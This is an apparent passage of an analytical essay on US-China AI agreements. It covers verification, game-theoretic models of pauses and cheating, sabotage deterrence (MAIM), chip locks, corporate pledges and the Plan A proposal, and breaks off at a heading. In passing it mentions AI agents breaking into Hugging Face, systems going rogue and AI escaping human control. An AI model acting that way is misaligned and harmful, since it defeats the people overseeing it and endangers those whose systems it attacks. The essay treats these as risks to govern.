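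Daley argues that neither number came from science. Politicians decide whether they can accept the doubt that instruments leave. Using the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he describes how opponents of a test ban exploited a real technical problem, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language in 1963, so more visits alone might not have saved the ban.

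Daley expects fear of spying and demands for access to reinforce each other in AI agreements. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country will demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily solve this, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule or weaknesses from apparently harmless records. Governments also have to consider what a rival might learn from the same records with the software available ten years later.

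The follower's calculation shows when better monitoring could prevent a deal. Suppose A will sign only if inspectors have at least an 80 per cent chance of catching B each year, and each visit has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Five visits a year would raise the chance to 83 per cent. Suppose also that B trusts A's promise, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that refusing would lead to deployment, and loses secrets worth 0.1 points on each visit. Refusing is then worth 6.4 points to B and signing with five visits is worth 6.5, so they can agree.

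Suppose new software raises the chance of detection to 50 per cent per visit but triples the loss of secrets. A would then accept as few as three visits, but three would reduce B's payoff to 6.1, so B would refuse a deal that was possible before the software improved detection.

Daley's conclusion depends on secrets leaking faster than detection improves. If each visit with the new software took only 0.15 points from B, three visits would leave it with 6.55, and the technology would have made agreement easier. He therefore wants engineers to measure what monitoring equipment reveals beyond whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country see what inspectors have collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole system could do so against a rival government.

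He also recommends that both sides test equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but took two decades to develop ideas that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing far too fast for a programme that long.

### What verification does for a threat

A threat can sometimes persuade the other side to accept verification that would expose its secrets. In the example with the new software, B would accept three visits if it thought the chance of deployment was above 65 per cent instead of 60. Daley and Friedman both argue that verification can't create a deal when no terms are acceptable to both sides. A credible threat may create such terms, but it doesn't let A check whether B has complied.

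Verification turns A's demand into something B can satisfy. If A demands a training cap, a complete list of chips and access for inspectors, and B complies, A can't easily claim afterwards that B has not done enough. A's president also needs evidence to answer officials or companies at home that want to deploy the model and will say that B is cheating. It is easier for the president to hold back with an inspectors' report than with an assurance from B's ambassador.

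The evidence has to be good enough to protect a country that complies. Suppose A will deploy whenever inspectors report a violation, and a B that complies gets 7 points if A does not deploy and 2 if A does. If the chance of a false report is *f*, signing is worth 7 − 5*f* to B. B expects 6.4 points from refusing, so it should refuse if *f* is above 12 per cent, even if it intends to comply.

B will want to check A as well. In the original example, A promised to leave its model switched off, and B can't confirm this by counting A's chips. Equipment that recognised approved models could show that the model A had threatened to deploy was not running in A's declared data centres. B would still need the search for hidden chips to rule out a copy running elsewhere.

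## Keeping an agreement: threats to resume development or to sabotage

Suppose B has signed, both countries have paused, and a year later inspectors find a secret training run in B. A has warned that it will resume development if B breaks the cap. The response window is the time A has to do so before B's new model takes away A's lead. If the window is too short, or if A would rather stay paused than race, B can cheat with little fear of the consequences.

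Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) to study whether a long pause such as the one in Plan A could last. In that scenario, the United States and China stop developing stronger AI models in 2035 and start again in 2040.

### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's main example, B is six months behind A when both stop research on more capable models. They continue safety research and keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months.

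If B secretly resumed on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with A, twice its original lag. B normally makes most of its progress (81 per cent at the start of the example) by picking up ideas from A. As B approaches A's paused level, it has fewer ideas left to pick up and must rely on its own slower research.

A secret project that starts later has more chips to work with. If B started one a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it started after two years, only 5.7 months. Inspectors who always found cheating within ten months would therefore protect A at the start of the pause, but not a year later. A could not detect this change by comparing the two countries' models, because the gap between them would be the same.

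The window shrinks because the stock of chips grows, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would prevent this. But their companies would then struggle to serve more customers, which makes such an agreement harder to sign.

### Whether the leader would really resume

Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, shown here before the cost of monitoring.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
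| --- | --- |
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the first section. After inspectors catch B, A can get 1.0 by resuming or 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. The payoffs come from these assumptions:

- *Y* = 1 is the value of survival to a country, apart from any control over advanced AI.
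- *Z* = 4 is the extra value of having that control.
- *χ* = 0.5 is the share of control that a country expects to get if both race.
- *p*₁ = 0.2 is the chance of catastrophe if one country advances, and *p*₂ = 0.4 is the chance if both do. (If neither does, it is 0.1.)
- *c* = 0.8 is the cost of developing AI, and *d* = 0.2 is the cost of pausing.

A catastrophe destroys both *Y* and *Z*, so if A races, its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0. If A waits and lets B take full control, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

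In general, A will resume if

(1 − *p*₂)*χZ* > *c* − *d* + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*Y*

The left side is the share of control that A wins back by racing, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the expected loss from making a catastrophe more likely. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is believable.

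A more dangerous race weakens the threat, because a higher *p*₂ lowers the left side and raises the right. With Gan's other values fixed, the two sides are equal when 2(1 − *p*₂) = 0.6 + (*p*₂ − 0.2), or when *p*₂ is about 53 per cent. Above that, A does better by letting B go ahead alone. If B knows this, it can cheat even if inspectors are certain to catch it.

Gan's paper doesn't calculate this threshold, but it includes a case beyond it. The technical half of the model takes its risk figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which full-speed development by one country has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With two countries racing, Gan gets 80 per cent. At that level of risk, A would not resume development if B cheated at the start of the pause. A's threat to resume becomes believable after 6.1 months, because safety research during the pause has by then made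 a race less likely to end in catastrophe. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation is possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4.

Gan also tried a milder version in which a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe. A's threat is believable from the first day, but a pause prevents so little harm that the countries would hardly pay to monitor it, and cooperation ends after 0.1 months. An agreement that relies on this threat therefore works only if the danger is large enough to be worth avoiding but not so large that nobody would dare to resume development. Governments that think a race would probably be fatal have the best reason to sign, but they would need some other way to punish cheating.

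### How much monitoring is enough

B gets 2.5 points if it complies. If it cheats and inspectors find out in time, A resumes development and B gets 1.0. If they don't, B gets 3.2. At a detection probability of 32 per cent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points, so any higher probability deters B. This threshold is low because B gains only 0.7 points if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

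Inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project within the response window. If they uncover secret projects at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they miss one throughout a window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 per month is enough, which means that inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project.

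Better monitoring also costs more. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 × *m*. Pausing is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so the highest rate either country will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Dividing 0.383 by this rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If B can catch up in less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
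| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8. Gan's example stops there because the pause is due to end at month 36, and if B began cheating later, it would not catch up before A resumed on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not sign at all.

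Any delay in resuming also uses up part of the window. If A needs two months to restart training, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A therefore has a reason to keep its engineers and data centres ready during the pause, although B might take this as a sign that A is about to cheat.

The countries can also make the agreement more valuable. If B matches A's safety research and inspectors also verify this, the pause becomes safer for both countries and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

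The window is shorter when the rivals are closer. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months by its own research, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not reach an agreement at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost. In the main example, B's own research achieves only what 1.7 per cent of A's computing power would. A real follower with its own large data centres would probably do better, so the shorter windows may be more realistic than the 12 months Gan starts with.

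A detection rate of 32 per cent would also alarm most governments, since about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed. This doesn't matter in the model, because B never tries to cheat. But if A has misjudged B's payoffs, B might cheat, and A would have little protection. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, inspectors would catch only about 49 per cent of secret projects begun on the first day.

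### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. This is a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. The baseline payoffs are easy to confirm by hand. The dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last.

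The model also simplifies cheating by assuming that inspectors never accuse an innocent country, that B can't stop once it has started, and that B gains its advantage merely by overtaking A's paused AI model. In one of Gan's simulations, B cheats from the first day while A waits for the full 36 months, and A still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. If only the winner of the whole race gained anything, B would have no reason to cheat in this way.

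Adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each country expects the other to cheat, both do better by cheating, even after they have signed an agreement and paid for inspectors. The threat to resume development can support an agreement between countries that expect each other to comply, but it can't create that expectation.

The shrinking window depends less on these choices. Gan varied the risks, how similar the rivals were and how long the race lasted, and the window still shrank whenever computing power kept growing. Negotiators could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year or by setting an earlier date for both sides to resume.

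### When chips enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025) also conclude that an agreement is more stable when a party that cheats gains only a small lead. Their report, *Part III*, is the last of three on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would come from sealed second processors like those described in the previous section.

The model has two equal powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, being the first to cheat is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × the chance of winning. This is less than the value of keeping the agreement if the chance of winning is below about 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent, so a small head start could make cheating worthwhile.

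In the model, a high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a country that was sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1 divided by the value of winning, which is 67 per cent in their example, but their inequality gives 33 per cent.

They assume that the other country will start racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. This is always rational under their payoffs, because a catastrophe is no worse for a country than losing the race. They concede that real governments would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. In that case, a greater danger would make the agreement more attractive but the threat to race in response to cheating less believable, as in Gan's model.

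Chips could support an agreement just by reporting how they are used, which would leave governments to respond to violations. Alternatively, they could block forbidden jobs and accept new rules only with the digital signatures of all the major powers. The second design seems safer, since no country could easily leave the agreement on its own.

But Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on chip locks. If B found a way to unlock its chips, A might need a long time to unlock its own, so A couldn't carry out its threat to resume when it needed to. With reporting alone, A could respond as soon as it detected a violation, which would keep B's chance of winning closer to even.

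Locks would be better than reporting if a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive lead before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible when they wrote. Locks would also make the agreement less likely to collapse suddenly. Under a reporting agreement, both countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a single violation could set off a very fast race.

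Locked chips would also need regular updates, because negotiators would have to revise the rules as AI changed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules might expire after about three months unless the major powers approved a new one. A country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could then refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules.

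### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Instead of threatening to resume its own project, A could threaten to disable B's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate its rivals and even overcome their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could probably carry out the threat, because leading AI projects depend on large, visible data centres, fragile supply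 chains and companies with weak security. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that people could easily lose control of it.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack, but a country would carry out a MAIM threat before its rival had finished the system it feared. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison supports their claim that states act early against weapons they fear, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

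Sabotage can be easier to threaten than a race. Suppose that A could disable B's secret project and restore the pause. In Gan's example, that would be worth 2.5 points to A before monitoring costs, while resuming development would be worth 1.0. If sabotage might also start a war that destroyed everything A valued, A would still prefer it to resuming if it thought the chance of such a war was below about 56 per cent. The threshold is high because a race already has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, and because the calculation assumes that sabotage always works. Still, the example shows that a government too frightened of AI to resume its own development might be quite willing to sabotage another government's project.

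A country far behind in AI could also threaten sabotage, although a threat to resume its own research would not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country that might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

### Whether the threat of sabotage leads to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary. They want states to use the threat of attack as leverage for inspections, and don't advocate attacks themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would provide one. A government that could prove it was nowhere near a forbidden project would be less likely to suffer an attack based on bad intelligence. Once an agreement existed, the same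 threat would give each side a reason to keep it.

The proposal faces a difficulty that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it stops or suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop. Suppose B gets 4 points in either case and 14 if its project succeeds. It should then go ahead if it has any chance of success.

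Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and would face steadily harsher responses. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it only pushed B towards less dangerous methods. But A could change B's calculation more directly by offering something in return for stopping. If an agreement let B keep its ordinary AI business and made stopping worth 7 points, B would go ahead only if it thought its chance of success was above 30 per cent. The threat of sabotage needs a conditional offer in much the same way as a threat to deploy does.

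The threat could also make B less willing to admit inspectors. As Daley argues, a country that proves its compliance may show a rival where to strike. If A has openly threatened B's data centres, a list of their locations and weaknesses is more useful to A and more dangerous for B to hand over. B would want a believable promise that A would not use the information to attack while B complied. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that ways to make non-aggression credible or to share the benefits of AI might help countries move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. They list this as a research question, and nobody has yet worked out the steps.

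### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption behind the idea, that rivals can detect some level of AI progress and stop it in time. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, so a rival that waited for it to begin would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months or years. They add that if those projections are wrong, states could draw an earlier line and enforce it with inspections.

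They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is sudden and obvious, while AI research can become more automated a little at a time, which gives a country room for the gradual violations that Schelling described. A training cap agreed by both sides would give the threat a clearer line than A could draw by itself.

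Rivals also need to know about each other's AI projects. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in related work with Oscar Delaney, compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that these critics doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could tell who had attacked them. They respond that MAIM doesn't depend on either, because its purpose is to stop a project, not to avenge an attack. This answers the objection about attribution, but a state still can't stop a project it hasn't detected. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic they cite, warned that rivals may see little of each other's progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger.

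Barnett and Scher think that the standoff would be stable only if rivals could see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while leading models need many thousands of chips, but better training methods could change that. In their own judgment, the risk of war is high if rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects and low under the international halt that they favour. They say that thinking about the sabotage scenario is still at an early stage.

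A company that protects its models well would also weaken the standoff. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They say that if a country did so anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

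But companies have good reasons to improve security that have nothing to do with other governments. They need to stop criminals from stealing their models and stop the models from escaping. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. A company, or a government that had just watched AI agents break into Hugging Face, seems very unlikely to choose security that weak.

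Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence against a country that is trying to dominate everyone else. Both descriptions could be accurate, and a government under attack would probably respond without settling the argument first.

Aarne and Petrie propose a less violent mutual threat. Each group of countries could hold a digital key that would let it shut down much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use the keys regularly, but a country that was falling behind could threaten to use its key to make the leader slow down or share its technology. If A acted on a false alarm, it could turn B's chips back on, whereas it could not undo physical damage. But B would first have to install the locks and give A a key, which it would be unlikely to do unless the two countries already had an agreement.

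## Conditional offers and matching pledges

Country A could drop its threat and tell country B, "We will stop if you stop." This is a matching pledge, a promise to show restraint as long as enough others do the same. Companies can make such pledges too, but when several are racing, they have to specify how many must join.

### A pledge among four firms

Suppose four firms lead in AI. The table gives each firm's payoff compared with a race among all four.

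| Firms that pause | Payoff to each firm that pauses | Payoff to each firm that races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

A firm that pauses alone loses 3 points, but firms that pause gain if at least three do. This is still a prisoner's dilemma like the one between A and B, because each firm does better by racing whatever the others do. If two others pause, for example, a firm gets 3 by racing and 2 by pausing. All four therefore race and get 0 each, instead of the 4 each they would get if all paused.

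Now suppose each firm can sign a promise to pause on 1 June if all four have signed by 31 May. If another firm refuses, the pause never starts, so signing doesn't change a firm's payoff. If the other three have signed, signing raises the fourth firm's payoff from 0 to 4. No firm can lose by signing, as long as every firm keeps the promise.

However, any one firm can block the pause. The firms could require only three signatures, but then each would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign, since racing while the other three pause is worth 5. If they all wait for somebody else to sign, there is no pause.

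The wording of the condition also matters. If every firm promises to pause "once two others have paused", none has to go first, and all four can race indefinitely without breaking that promise. Setting a common date for the pause avoids this.

Signing becomes risky when firms cannot check whether the others have paused. Suppose three firms have agreed to pause while a fourth races, and each thinks each of the other two is 60 per cent likely to keep its word. A firm that pauses honestly gains 2 points if both others pause, loses 1 if one secretly races and loses 3 if both secretly race. On average it loses about a quarter of a point, so it should not sign. To make signing worthwhile, it would need to be about 65 per cent sure of each of the others.

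### What Anthropic promised and what it made conditional

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks. It committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as the reason the loss in the second row of the table above. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors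 are blazing ahead".

The old pledge was less firm than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

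The new policy separates the company's own plans from what it would do if others did the same.

| Undertaking in the February 2026 policy | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Keep at least the existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | None |
| Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | None |
| Meet a published list of safety goals | None, but Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments |
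| Make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards | Strong evidence that they work better, at a comparable cost |
| Stay in line with stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Confidence that other relevant developers are doing so |

The stricter recommendations include security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund say Anthropic would also adopt stronger measures if it had a clear lead. A firm with a long lead loses less by slowing down alone.

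In their account, Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it if they do. Both policies are conditional, but they could lead to very different outcomes. If all four firms in the example started high, they would stay there until one lowered its standard, whereas if they all started low, each could wait indefinitely for the others to raise theirs.

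The condition may also be hard to apply. Anthropic wants developers of dangerous models to make a "strong argument" that the models are safe, but it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments, preferably under harmonized national laws.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Competitors have little reason to change their plans because of a promise they expect a firm to break, so Anthropic may have given up less influence than it seems.

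Anthropic lost trust by making the change, because many people had understood the old pledge as binding. That loss of trust could make its conditional promises less persuasive. Anthropic also revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The contents page of the July version still lists an appendix of Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, but a rival has to allow for Anthropic rewriting them.

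OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in without asking anyone else to stop, so the pause differed from a conditional offer or matching pledge.

### A treaty that waits for a danger signal

Governments could make a pause depend on how dangerous AI has become. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in late 2024, would commit at least the United States and China to halting potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached.

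The proposal would not affect existing systems or later ones built for a single task, such as finding new medicines. Developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year. The proposal's supporters say society accepts that level of risk from nuclear reactors.

Such a treaty should be easier to sign than an immediate pause, because neither government has to give up anything yet and neither knows for certain who will be ahead when the danger point arrives. The difficulty comes later, when one of them is ahead and its own institute has to announce that the point has been reached. Williams and Freund describe the same problem inside Anthropic. Reaching a higher threshold would have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that it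 had reached one.

The treaty would therefore need a rule for disagreements between institutes. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each have an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, and they judge independently. If both must agree to a halt, they will stop a real danger 64 per cent of the time and cause a needless halt 1 per cent of the time. If either alone can order a halt, the figures rise to 96 and 19 per cent. The leader would probably prefer the first rule, because its own institute could then block a halt.

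Critics also object that the plan means racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a similar pattern in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He said that in about 100 war games about advanced AI, players quite often had the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually after a system had gone rogue. Games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but these suggest that governments may not become frightened enough to agree until it is too late.

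### Plan A as a bargain

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends, would start earlier. The United States and China would ban rapid bursts of progress in which AI systems automate AI research. Developers would publish their training methods but not their model weights, and companies in other countries could catch up.

Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept because it is behind, and its leaders, who share American worries about the technology, would prefer an enforced tie to the loss they expect.

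But the same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 points and the loser nothing, while a tie gives each country 5. If both governments think the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 2 points on average to China and 8 to the United States, so only China would prefer a tie. Friedman raises a similar objection to the terms of a deal. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to China.

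Kokotajlo agrees that the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal. He replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, but the agreement would lock in its lead in computing power. If those terms are still too generous to China, negotiators can adjust them.

The risk of catastrophe also makes racing less valuable. If a catastrophe would leave both countries with nothing, the United States should accept an even split once it thinks a race has more than a 38 per cent chance of causing one. If it gets 6.5 points and China 3.5, the threshold falls to 19 per cent, and China still does better than by racing. These figures assume that the deal itself is safe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, which would raise the thresholds to about 47 and 31 per cent. He thinks a race would more likely than not end with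 humans losing control, so he should still prefer an even split to racing. An American official who put the risk from a race at 10 per cent should reject both splits.

Kokotajlo also argues, for people who doubt that AI will escape control, that a race could start a world war or let a president or the head of an AI company become a dictator. He calls presidents and company heads the hardest people to persuade, because they might be tempted to race to take control themselves. They would also have the most say over whether the United States signed an agreement.

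A critic raised a similar problem about China in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The critic said Plan A could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to accept it. Another participant replied that those leaders could lose far more if the United States built superintelligence first.

That reply works only if Chinese leaders expect to lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that they probably don't. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. If Chinese leaders thought they had a 60 per cent chance of winning and American leaders thought they had an 80 per cent chance, both would reject an even split unless they feared a catastrophe. An author from the AI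 Futures Project conceded that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but replied that the United States would have more reason to sign if China did catch up.

80,000 Hours reports that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, while Friedman says individual authors put it at 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman adds that, by the authors' own analysis, an agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

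### What other countries would want

The United States and China could not carry out Plan A alone, since other countries make chips and the machines that produce them. Astral Codex Ten says other governments would become observers with little or no vote. In return, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

Friedman thinks this underestimates the bargaining power of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which could ask for security guarantees, exemptions or a larger share of the industry. But if these countries were given real votes, China might refuse to join a body in which American allies could outvote it.

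Plan A also needs countries willing to host data centres that a rival might seize. For example, the United States would build new ones in Mongolia, where China could seize them if the agreement failed, and China would build in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Asked whether Canadians would accept this, Kokotajlo said negotiators could choose another country. He expects several to volunteer in exchange for money, part ownership or a say in how AI develops. He said other governments would have to take part in the talks from the start.

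### The threat that would hold Plan A together

Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, which would make any later race much faster than one today. These foreign data centres are meant to address this by letting each country destroy the other's new chips, either by seizing the data centres or by withholding a code that the chips need to keep working. This is intended to cause economic damage without starting a war.

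*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one example from the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese research method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The essay argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid such contests, and that either government would be unlikely to put its economy at a rival's mercy on these terms. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States does, it might even gain by destroying both countries' supplies. The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure and still considered the plan better than no agreement.

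A government might also be unwilling to use this power. Suppose the United States would lose 3 points from destroying the chips and 10 from Chinese dominance. It should act only if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 30 per cent. If its economy came to depend on AI so much that the loss from destroying the chips rose to 6 points, the threshold would be 60 per cent. The threat would therefore become less believable as the agreement made both countries richer.

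Kokotajlo wants destroying chips to require a large sacrifice, so that nobody does it over an ordinary trade dispute. He accepts that a country whose project looked only moderately dangerous could go ahead, betting that the other would not carry out its threat. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because researchers would have had several more years to work on safety.

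Friedman warns that vulnerable data centres could tempt a country to strike first or to act on a false alarm. He suggests starting with narrower, reversible exchanges, such as limited inspections in return for some relief from export controls.

### Whether an offer needs a threat

An offer to stop if a rival stops also implies a threat to continue if the rival doesn't. The threat puts little pressure on a rival that already expects a race, but without it the rival may have no reason to stop.

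In the four-firm example, if the fourth firm knows that the other three will pause no matter what it does, it will race and get 5 points. If the others will pause only when all four sign, it gets 4 points for signing and 0 for refusing, so it should sign.

However, the others may not carry out this threat. If the fourth firm refuses to join, the other three can write a new pledge among themselves and get 2 points each, which is better than a race among all four. The fourth firm can foresee this and hold out for its 5 points. To get it to join, the others need to offer it a reward of slightly more than 1 point, or a regulator needs to impose a penalty of that size for racing. A law that bound all four would remove the problem, which is one reason for Anthropic to want regulation as well as voluntary pledges.

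An offer is more likely to work without further pressure when both sides already want restraint and each only needs to know that the other will join. Otherwise it may fail, as the Baruch Plan did when the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should restrain its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggests requiring developers to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, down from perhaps half today. By his rough guess, this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to gain little ground, because its developers copy so much from American ones.

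If he is right, the United States would lose much less by going first than the lone firm in the table does. Going first would also show China that the United States was willing to accept limits. If China then raced ahead, the United States could propose a formal agreement while keeping the data centres it would need to return to full speed.

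## Pressure, chips and talks between the United States and China

No government appears to have publicly threatened to deploy an AI system unless a rival accepts limits. The United States and China have instead pressured each other by restricting trade in goods the other needs, mainly advanced chips and rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and electronics). By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to train fewer or smaller models. Their dealings are still the closest thing to a real test of how an AI leader and a follower bargain.

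### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

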